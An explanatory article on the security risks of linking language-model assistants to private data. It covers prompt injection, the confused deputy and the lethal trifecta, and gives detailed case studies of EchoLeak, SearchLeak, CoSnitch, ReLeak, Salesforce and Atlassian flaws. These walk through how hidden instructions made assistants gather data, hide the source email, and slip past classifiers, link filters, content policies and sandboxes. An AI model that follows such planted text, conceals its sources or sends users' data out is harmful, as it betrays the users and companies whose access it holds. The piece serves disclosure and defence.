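# Security risks of connecting language models to private data

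## How a language model gets access to private data, and where that access can fail

A language model is a program that computes a likely continuation of a given text, called the prompt. Developers train it largely on public writing, so it starts out without access to a particular company's mail, contracts or customer records. Software makers connect it to this data to build assistants for work, and many of these assistants can also send messages, change records or run programs. Private data can then reach people who have no right to it, and outsiders can get an assistant to do things its owner never asked for.

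How bad either harm gets depends mostly on what the model is connected to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

### How private data reaches the model

The simplest way to connect a model to private data is through search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) paired a model with a searchable index of Wikipedia, so the model could use facts from the index as well as those stored in its weights (the numbers that make up the model) during training. Its answers were more specific and more factual than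 those of a comparable model that used only its weights. A company can replace Wikipedia with its own files without retraining the model. Microsoft does something like this for its customers with an index of vectors, lists of numbers that represent passages of text, so that a search can return related material as well as exact matches.

Tool calls let a model request actions as well as data. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A model that runs in such a loop is an agent, and the software around it is the harness. The harness supplies the agent's prompts, memory, tools, credentials and approval rules. It matters for security because the model only produces text, and the harness controls which requests are carried out, such as opening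 a file or sending a message.

The harness uses a connector to reach an outside service such as a mail provider. The user approves the connection once, and the service issues an access token, which lets an application into the account without the user's password. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains that an MCP server can be anything from a tiny script on the user's own machine to a full cloud service.

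Agents may also have persistent memory: notes that the harness saves in one session and puts into the prompt in a later one.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Ines works in customer service at an industrial pump manufacturer. A dairy has written to complain about a late delivery, and she asks her AI assistant to draft a reply. The assistant can read her email and search the company's customer table and the web.

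Before the model computes anything, the harness assembles a prompt containing the assistant maker's standing instructions, a description of each tool, a saved note that Ines likes short replies, and her request. Ines sees only her request. Each tool's description comes from whoever wrote the tool, and Microsoft (2025) warned that the owner of a remotely hosted server can change it after the user has approved the connection. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) covers a newer Microsoft warning that poisoned descriptions can steer agents into leaking data through calls the user has already approved.

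The model next requests the dairy's mail. The harness fetches it with Ines's access token and adds it to the prompt, along with a haulage company's message that the dairy had forwarded. The model then queries the customer table, which returns the dairy's contract terms and discount. Finally, it searches for news of a road closure that the haulier mentioned, and the harness adds the text of a local news page. The prompt now contains text written by the assistant's maker, several toolmakers, Ines, the dairy, the haulier and a journalist, plus rows from a database. Only the maker and Ines should be telling the assistant what job to do.

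Their permissions differ too. The mail search could find whatever Ines can find. In this example, the table query ran under a single service account that the firm set up for all its staff, which can read every customer's row. Microsoft describes a stricter arrangement for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Copilot adds material from the company's mail, chats and documents to the user's prompt before sending it to the model, but it can draw only on what the signed-in user may already open. This keeps one employee's assistant out of another's files, but it doesn't protect against a stranger whose message gets the assistant to misuse the employee's legitimate access.

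The draft on Ines's screen is the most visible of several places the assistant can send text. The search query already left the firm, and it may have carried words from the dairy's contract. Microsoft notes that Copilot Chat's web queries go to its Bing search service, which operates separately from Microsoft 365 under different data-handling terms. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists other routes: an image in the answer, which the user's browser fetches from an outside server without a click; a link that the user follows; and a tool call. Each of these outgoing requests can carry data. Anything the assistant writes to memory will also appear in later prompts, and the service that hosts the model receives the whole prompt.

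### Four layers, and a failure at each

Ines's assistant can fail at four places, and the remedies for each have little in common.

The agent layer consists of the model's decisions at run time about which text to follow and which tools to call. The haulier's message could contain a passage, invisible on screen, that tells the assistant to look up what other customers pay and include the figures in its reply. If the model complies, this is a prompt injection, meaning that text has made the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect because the text arrived in content that the model read while doing its job. Moving the prices to a place where the attacker can read them is exfiltration. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, whereas the injection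 in Ines's mail requires only actions that look proper in themselves, such as looking up prices, which is part of the assistant's work.

The data layer consists of the databases, document stores and memories that the model reads, along with their permissions. Here the weak point is the service account. Ines looks after forty customers, but a badly worded question could return every customer's terms, even without an attacker. The firm has ignored least privilege, the rule that each user or program should have only the access its task needs. Making the model more resistant to injection would not prevent this.

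The client layer consists of the devices and applications that act for the user and store the credentials for accessing the data. Malicious software on Ines's laptop could copy the access token for her mailbox. An attacker could then read her mail from another computer without using the model.

The base-model layer covers the trained model, the files it ships in and the service that hosts it. Someone who tampers with the model could build in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The hosting service can also expose data. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent roughly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and bait credentials. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to a newsletter's summary of the work, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets.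 Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, unauthorised access to customers' prompts by companies that sell model computing through marketplaces, and poor data handling. A contract that a firm like Ines's includes in a prompt can therefore leak even if the assistant makes no mistakes.

Other authors divide the system into more parts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages, four of which (data collection, pretraining, alignment and packaging) fall within the base-model layer. None of the eight covers the user's own computer, although a key stolen from it opens the same mailbox. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also count eight layers, arranged in a loop because an agent's actions produce new data that it may later retrieve. They call a failure that spreads along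 this loop a cascade, such as when a poisoned document leads to an action. Each of the four layers is therefore a place where a failure can start, though the failure may end in another.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Only the failure at the agent layer is peculiar to language models. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

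Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a website visitor's input into the middle of a command. If the visitor types characters that end the data and begin a new command, the database runs that command, which may reveal or delete the database's contents. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately as the placeholder's value, so the database cannot interpret the input as part of the command.

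Willison noticed that programmers were building prompts by joining strings together, the same careless practice that allows SQL injection. He hoped the same fix would work, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with two such inputs, as a reader pointed out, but text in the data input could still take control of the model. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

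The reason is that a harness may keep its instructions, the user's request and a retrieved mail in separate fields, but it joins them into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to run the model. The model computes the next token from everything before it. *Agentic AI and Security* describes what looks like a conversation as a single document that keeps growing. A harness can label the haulier's message as information only, but the label is more text in the same document, so it changes what the model is likely to do without ruling anything out.

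*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes from this that the popular comparison between the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He thinks there is a good chance that none will ever come. This is a judgement about present models, not a proof, and he grants that training, labelling and detection can lower the odds of a successful attack. Some recent designs also place the boundary in ordinary software outside the model. Google's security staff have a similar expectation. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

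### The confused deputy

David C suggests replacing the comparison to SQL injection with an older one, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

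The compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not. According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when the operators added the new permission. He concluded that the program drew authority from both its owner and its user, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. He proposed giving the program a specific key for each file, which would both identify the file and authorise its use. A customer without a key to the billing records could then never get the compiler to write to them.

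In Ines's office, the haulier is in the customer's position. It cannot read the price list itself, but a hidden passage in a forwarded email may be enough to let it use the assistant's access. Every permission check passes because the request comes from Ines's assistant. Hardy's compiler could have used the right key for each job once it had separate keys, but a language model cannot reliably record whose words led to a given tool call. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises anyone deciding what tools to give an assistant to assume that an attacker may one day have direct use of all of them.

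### From indirect injection to the "lethal trifecta"

Goodside had typed his hostile text himself. In February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the text comes from somebody else, and called this indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools much like Ines's: web search, mail, an address book and a store for notes. Each tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and the assistant had no access to real systems.

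Planted text still steered the assistant. In one trial, an incoming message caused it to read the address book and forward the message to the people listed there, as a computer worm would. In another, the model copied part of the injected instructions into its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. This brought the instructions back into the prompt, and the model followed them again.

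The team also tested Bing Chat, which was already in public use, by hiding instructions in a web page that was stored on their own computer and that the chatbot could read. Bing Chat drew personal details out of a researcher playing a journalist, then pressed him to follow a link. Microsoft's filters blocked some hostile prompts when a user typed them into the chat, but not when they came from a web page. The attacks worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. They depended heavily on the surrounding text and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

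Over the next two years, researchers reported flaws of this type in many products. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists cases from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server in the spring of 2025. From these cases he identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. Ines's assistant meets all three. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the listed flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but the models remained prone to following planted text. A user who combines tools from different suppliers can therefore bring the three conditions together without any one vendor being able to notice.

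The rule is easy to apply, but it deliberately covers only theft. It does not cover an attack that makes an agent delete records without sending anything anywhere. In October 2025 Meta published a variant, the Agents Rule of Two, whose third condition includes changing the state of a system as well as communicating externally. Meta advises that an agent should meet no more than two of the conditions in one session until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections. Neither rule covers the laptop at the client layer, where a thief can use a copied token without any untrusted content or model.

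### Demonstrations, flaws and intrusions

Reports about these risks mix three kinds of evidence that support different conclusions. The first, a laboratory demonstration such as the mock assistant of Greshake and colleagues, shows that an attack can work under conditions the researchers chose. The second is a flaw that researchers find in a product people use, such as the one described in *EchoLeak* (2025), which the security group Aim Labs discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed to Microsoft. Such a flaw shows that customers were exposed, but not whether anyone else exploited it. The third is a real intrusion, in which someone reaches a victim's systems or data without permission. Only intrusions show what attackers currently bother to do, but they are a poor guide to what attackers could do, since victims may never notice a theft or may keep quiet about it.

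In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or about one affected page per 100,000 addresses. About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Their purposes included disrupting AI systems, manipulating reputations, protecting content and detecting bots. The researchers also ran 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models. Smaller models given the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, up to 8 per cent of the time, and compliance fell when models also received the page's structure.

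In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes a similar search of a large public archive of web pages. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude efforts at data theft, but no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. An attacker who wants Ines's price list would more likely email her, and both surveys would miss that attack because they covered only the public web.

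Some cases fall between the categories. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when some calls began to return a long block of English text addressed to the agent instead of ordinary answers. The text asked for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such requests, described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. The instructions reached a working agent through a tool that its user had good reason to trust, but the developer supplied no data, there is no sign that any other agent did, and the company has not said whether it received any.

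## Microsoft 365 Copilot: messages and links that made the assistant leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an obvious target for security researchers. *EchoLeak* reports that more than 10,000 businesses had connected it to their work by mid-2024, and it meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. Between June 2025 and December 2026, several teams published ways to extract data from it or from the consumer version of Copilot. They found these flaws in products people were using, but none of the reports names a customer who lost data through them.

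### EchoLeak: one email against three safeguards

Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025. The team assumed an attacker who can only send an email and has no account at the victim's company, no malware on its computers and no way to query its Copilot. The victim is an employee who occasionally uses Copilot for ordinary work, and Copilot can read anything that employee has permission to read.

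The attacker could not choose when the attack would run, because the email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a normal question and Copilot's search retrieved the email as relevant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes how Aim Labs made this more likely by filling its email with passages on several subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, each with the same instructions. The attack counts as zero-click because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link.

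Microsoft screened the model's input with a classifier, a program trained to recognise and block injected instructions. The email got past it because it was worded as a request from one person to another and never mentioned Copilot, an assistant or AI. Copilot still followed the request. The email also contained an instruction, presented as a compliance requirement, that nobody refer to it. Copilot followed that too, so the victim could not see which message had shaped the answer.

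An injection alone does not give an outsider the data, because Copilot's answer appears on the victim's screen. Copilot also could not send email by itself. The injected text therefore made Copilot put private data into a web address on the attacker's server and include that address in its answer as a link. Opening the link sends the whole address, including the data, to the server. To prevent this, Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it caught only links written in the usual form of the notation Copilot uses. The attack used another form, so the link stayed in the answer, though the victim still had to click on it.

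Using an image instead of a link removed the need for a click, since browsers load images automatically. The image filter had the same gap as the link filter. However, a third safeguard, the content security policy, lists the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

The last step used Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, whose domain Microsoft had included on the list of approved sites. One function in Teams would fetch an outside address on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested it from the attacker's server, using the address that contained the data. The victim would have seen, at most, a broken image.

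Only the first of these steps depends on a language model. A filter that recognizes one notation but not another is an ordinary programming error, and so is a list of trusted sites that includes one that forwards requests to any address. *EchoLeak* matches both errors to standard categories of flaw in web applications. Programmers can fix such errors completely once they know of them, but they cannot completely fix the model's tendency to follow instructions in the email.

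Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the material at risk as any data in Copilot's context, meaning its prompt. This is less than everything the employee could open, but it is likely to be the material the employee cares about at that moment. If Ines had asked Copilot about the dairy's discount, the dairy's terms would have been in the prompt next to the hostile email.

Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation" because an outsider's text made the assistant access the company's data. Willison doubted that it needed a name. He had seen the same attack in about a dozen products and attributed it to the familiar problem of mixing instructions and data in one prompt.

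### From discovery to disclosure

Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and fixed the flaw in May, about four months after learning of it. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory numbered CVE-2025-32711 (CVE is a public catalogue of software flaws) and Aim Labs published its research.

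Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. How much this proves depends on who could have noticed an attack. A victim would have seen little sign of one, only a broken image and an answer that never mentioned the email. Microsoft was much better placed to find traces because it ran the Teams function that relayed the requests, but it has not explained how it searched. *EchoLeak* calls the case the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That description is fair if "real-world" means that the attack worked on a real product, but the only people known to have carried it out are the researchers who reported it. The study relies on public reports and did not reproduce the attack.

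BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* advised readers to watch for messages that look like instructions to do something senseless, and to delete them. This would have been weak protection against EchoLeak, because Aim Labs had written its email to look like a sensible request and the attack did not require the victim to read it.

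### Why the severity scores disagree

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from answers to a fixed set of questions.

The two agree that an attacker could work over the internet without an account, any action by the user or unusual luck, which is worth 3.9 points for ease of attack. They also agree that the loss of confidentiality was high. The US database recorded no other damage, so it gave 3.6 points for impact and a total of 7.5.

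Microsoft gave two further answers. It recorded a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something as well as read it. It also recorded a change of scope, meaning that the harm reached beyond the component containing the flaw. Together these raise the impact to 4.7 points, and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 when the scope changes:

(4.7 + 3.9) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

Scope depends on whether Copilot and the mail and files it reads count as one system. If they do, the leak stayed inside the vulnerable system. If Copilot is a separate program that gave away records belonging to others, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file, the harm crossed a boundary and Microsoft's higher figure makes sense. The second view fits better because the mailbox and document store worked correctly throughout. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely an attack was.

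### SearchLeak: the attacker's prompt inside a Microsoft link

On 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's data. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses, which Microsoft numbered CVE-2026-42824.

Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker put the instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft page instead of planting text for Copilot to find. When the victim opened the link, Copilot treated the instructions as the victim's own request. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection (a parameter is a value that a web address passes to a page). The victim had to click once but did not have to type anything, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed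 Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attacker did not need to break into an account or gain extra privileges. Tools that check links for phishing were unlikely to flag it, because the link led to Microsoft.

The remaining two weaknesses, both ordinary web security flaws, let the data out. One was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The software that makes the markup in an answer harmless could finish too late. The other flaw let an attacker make a Microsoft server send a request on their behalf. The server belonged to Teams in EchoLeak and to the search engine Bing in SearchLeak.

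An attacker could reach data including emails, meeting details, company files and the one-time codes that services send to confirm a login. Those codes may also help the attacker get into accounts unrelated to Copilot.

Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, and the advisory data in STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) list no known exploitation. The data class the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, a category that could apply to any web service. The severity scores differ again. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, while the US database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The 7.5 entry that STAR Labs reproduces marks user action as unnecessary, although the victim had to click. Correcting that answer lowers the score to 6.5, which may be how Microsoft arrived at its figure.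 These scores are a poor basis for ranking the Copilot flaws.

### CoSnitch: refusals that helped the attacker

Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a second attack chain. It concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The software vendor Hexnode notes that the research does not establish that Microsoft 365 Copilot was affected. Employees can still use a consumer assistant at work and connect it to accounts that hold work material.

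The main novelty here was the method of discovery. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how the researchers found the attack by talking to the assistant. Copilot's refusals came with reasons, and from each one the researchers learned a little more about how its safeguards worked. They asked about the reason and tried again until they had a link that would start a prompt of their choosing as soon as someone clicked on it. Varonis calls the technique "meta-hacking" and expects it to work on other assistants that take requests in ordinary language.

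With one click, an attacker could collect what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected other services, the attacker could also use the prompt to request addresses and passwords from Gmail messages, files in Google Drive and calendar events.

A separate part of the chain used Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared, the page could add instructions to Copilot's stored notes. The instructions remained after the user changed the password, signed out or moved to another device. Those are the usual responses to a suspected break-in, but they have no effect here because the attacker is not logged in. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the only reliable remedy is for users to review and reset the memory themselves.

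Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-24301, has a severity score of 8.8. The fix took eight months, twice as long as EchoLeak's, and Microsoft has not explained what it changed. Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

### ReLeak: three new ways out for the same kind of email

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak joined Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on. The fullest account outside Cato is *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the letter"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report.

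All three attacks began like EchoLeak. An employee received an email with hidden instructions and later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieved the email and followed the instructions. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

The flaw CVE-2026-124115 allowed confidential data to leak through images. Copilot placed the data in an image's address, and when the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing servers passed the request on to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar channel through Bing but needed a click to begin.

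Another route (CVE-2026-124132) used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. The email caused Copilot to save a document with a link that contained private data. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and processing this one sent the data out. In Cato's tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

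The most direct route (CVE-2026-78501) went through the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs. These run in a sandbox, a closed environment, and Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic goes in or out. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with two other Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affects those agents.

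Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft repaired the code interpreter on 17 September, the handling of generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft made all the repairs on its side.

Cato's own researchers built these attacks and reported them. On the day of publication, Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. The subheading of Faisal's article wrongly credits that statement to Microsoft. Some coverage is also misleading about who was behind the attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but no such campaign is known.

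### Did the fixes leave the cause in place?

The record supports much, but not all, of the usual explanation for this series, which is that each fix closed one route for leaking data while the model kept following instructions in the text it retrieved.

| Finding | How the instructions reached Copilot | How the data left | Click needed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image, relayed by Teams | No | May 2025 |
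| SearchLeak | Link that the victim opened | Request relayed by Bing | One | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link that the victim opened | Request to an outside server | One | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image, relayed by Bing | No | November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email that Copilot retrieved | Background processing of a saved file | No | November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email that Copilot retrieved | Connection from the code interpreter | No | September 2026 |

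EchoLeak and ReLeak fit this pattern well. More than a year after the EchoLeak fix, the same team could still send an email and have Copilot act on it, and Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of the three attacks. The known details of the EchoLeak fix also fit. *EchoLeak* mentions that Microsoft began to strip embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. The first change closes one route, while the second comes closer to addressing the cause but helps only if a company stops having Copilot read outside mail.

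Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack that used Bing, in June 2026, after Microsoft had already acted on it. Within about two months, Cato reported a similar channel through Bing. Microsoft appears to have fixed the first attack rather than the channel it used.

SearchLeak and CoSnitch fit less well because their main instructions arrived as the user's own request, not in retrieved text. A Microsoft page accepted a prompt from a link and ran it without asking the user to confirm it. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have followed them, since the harness presented the attacker's words as the user's. The conventional remedy is to show the user the prompt and wait for confirmation. Only the part of CoSnitch that planted notes in memory worked through text the model had been asked to read.

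Two of the ReLeak attacks used new Copilot features, the ability to write files and to run code, to get data out, so they do not show that an earlier fix was badly made. Faisal reports Cato's view that each added ability became another way for data to leave. If that is right, a vendor that closes these routes one at a time will not catch up while it keeps adding features.

A published attack shows that the model can be made to comply, but not how often it does. Cato used other AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws. Under the researchers' direction, those agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Copilot therefore did refuse, perhaps many times, but this is limited reassurance because an attacker needs only one version that works and can now automate the search for it.

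Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* also describes flaws in both the business and the consumer Copilot, which let data leak through a preview of web content. The researcher had reported them the year before, and Microsoft has patched them as CVE-2026-24299. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an outsider a live channel into a victim's Copilot session. The outsider could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask for next, whereas the attacker in EchoLeak had to write all the instructions in advance.

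### Microsoft's layered defence

In its 2025 account of its defenses against indirect injection, Microsoft describes several layers and assumes that some will fail. Standing instructions and special marking of outside text make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. A classifier looks for injections before they reach the model. If an injection succeeds, limits on what the assistant can read, requests for the user's consent and the blocking of known exfiltration methods are meant to prevent harm.

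On this view, the recurring leaks do not show that the layered approach is wrong. An attacker has to get through every layer in a single attack, and EchoLeak needed four separate steps. There is still no known victim, and when researchers find a way through, Microsoft can fix its servers and protect every customer the same day, without anyone having to install an update.

This is a reasonable defence of using layers, but a weaker one of these particular layers. Their protection multiplies only if an attacker has to get past them all without testing first, and anyone with a Copilot subscription can practise against each one before attacking the real target. CoSnitch was an extreme case because the assistant itself explained what was blocking the attack. Blocking known methods also does not stop the first attacker to use an unknown one, and customers remain exposed until Microsoft fixes the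 flaw. The fixes took about four months for EchoLeak, eight for CoSnitch and around three for the last of the ReLeak flaws.

Where a layer sits also matters. *EchoLeak* predicts that a strict content security policy would block an attack of its type and that labels on outside text would not, though it bases this on the design and not on experiments. But a content security policy governs only the browser, so even a flawless one would not have stopped the ReLeak attacks that used saved files and the code interpreter, because those requests came from Microsoft's own servers. To cover them, Microsoft would need to control every outgoing connection that Copilot can cause, including those that start minutes after the user has left.

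The same study proposes that Copilot never use mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, which would make EchoLeak fail by design. Many companies would find that hard to accept, because much office work combines outside mail with internal information. Ines's question about the dairy, for example, involves both an outside email and an internal price.

### Salesforce and Atlassian

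Other companies' assistants have similar flaws, so the problem is not peculiar to Microsoft's engineering. In September 2026 the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Agentforce, the agents that Salesforce offers to companies that store customer records in its software. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the attacker did not need an employee's email address. Many companies have a public web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce turns each entry into a record. An attacker could put hidden instructions in the form, and an Agentforce agent would follow them when it later processed the record as part of its normal work.

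The agent then looked up account data, such as company names and deal sizes, and sent it out. Zenity's researchers chose those fields as an example. The agent's query tool could reach much more, including, in a typical installation, accounts and contacts. No employee had to click on anything, and the attacker never logged in to Salesforce.

Salesforce had a safeguard against this, which removed links to sites the customer had not approved. The attack evaded it by using the domain name system, which converts site names into numerical addresses. A computer has to look up a site's name before contacting it, and the lookup can itself carry information to whoever runs the domain. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce closed the attack on 18 August when it finished repairing the link removal. This is the clearest instance of the pattern proposed for Copilot, since the repair blocked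 the route by which data left. Zenity warned that any other agent with what amounts to the lethal trifecta is open to the same kind of attack.

Atlassian's agent Rovo works across the company's products for tracking tasks and sharing documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a file containing a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise some tickets (task records). Rovo searched tickets and documents, added what it found to a web address that the attacker controlled, and opened the address with its own tool for reading web pages, without needing anyone's approval. The injection could also have come from another source, such as a support ticket from an outsider.

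Rovo's tool would open any address, including one the agent had just built from private data, so the leak required no browser, image or relay. Rovo also displayed images from outside servers, which created a second way to leak data. PromptArmor had already reported leaks through images in several other products, including the email application Superhuman and Hugging Face's chat.

The attack worked even if a company's administrators had switched off web search for Rovo. Many would have assumed that this cut the agent off from the web, but it only removed the ability to search, not the tool that opens the results. A user who went back to the chat afterwards would have seen sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the attack. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May and received thanks and a case number. After more than two months of further messages without a reply, it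 published the flaw while Rovo was still vulnerable.

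## Agents that query company databases

Companies keep much of their private data in databases, including records of customers, orders, prices and wages. To use this data, an agent has to write a query. The model chooses what data to request, and the database returns whatever part of it the agent's account has permission to read.

### From fixed queries to queries written on the spot

Before Ines had an assistant, she looked up customers in an ordinary program. Its programmers had written perhaps thirty queries, each with a blank where Ines entered a customer's name or an order number. Someone could read all thirty before the program went into use. None of them listed every customer's discount, so nobody could get that list through the program, even though its database account could read the whole table.

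A data agent writes its own database queries. Suppose Ines asks which of her customers have had the most late deliveries this year, and whether they have ordered less since. The harness gives the model her question and the schema, which describes the tables and their columns. The model writes a query that counts late deliveries per customer, and the harness runs it and adds the resulting rows to the prompt. If some counts look too high, the model might request a few of those deliveries, find in a free-text column that the customers had cancelled them, and write a new query that leaves them out. It then compares orders before and after the delays, and may write a short Python program to draw a chart.

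An agent writes its own database queries as it works, so nobody has reviewed them in advance. Each query depends on what the last one returned, so text in a table cell can influence the next query. A program with fixed queries only displays a customer's comment on the screen, provided its programmers have guarded against SQL injection. Fixed queries also limit which data the program retrieves, even if nobody has written that limit down. An agent that takes over the program's account can reach everything the account can read, so permissions that were harmless before become dangerous, as they did for the compiler in Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy."

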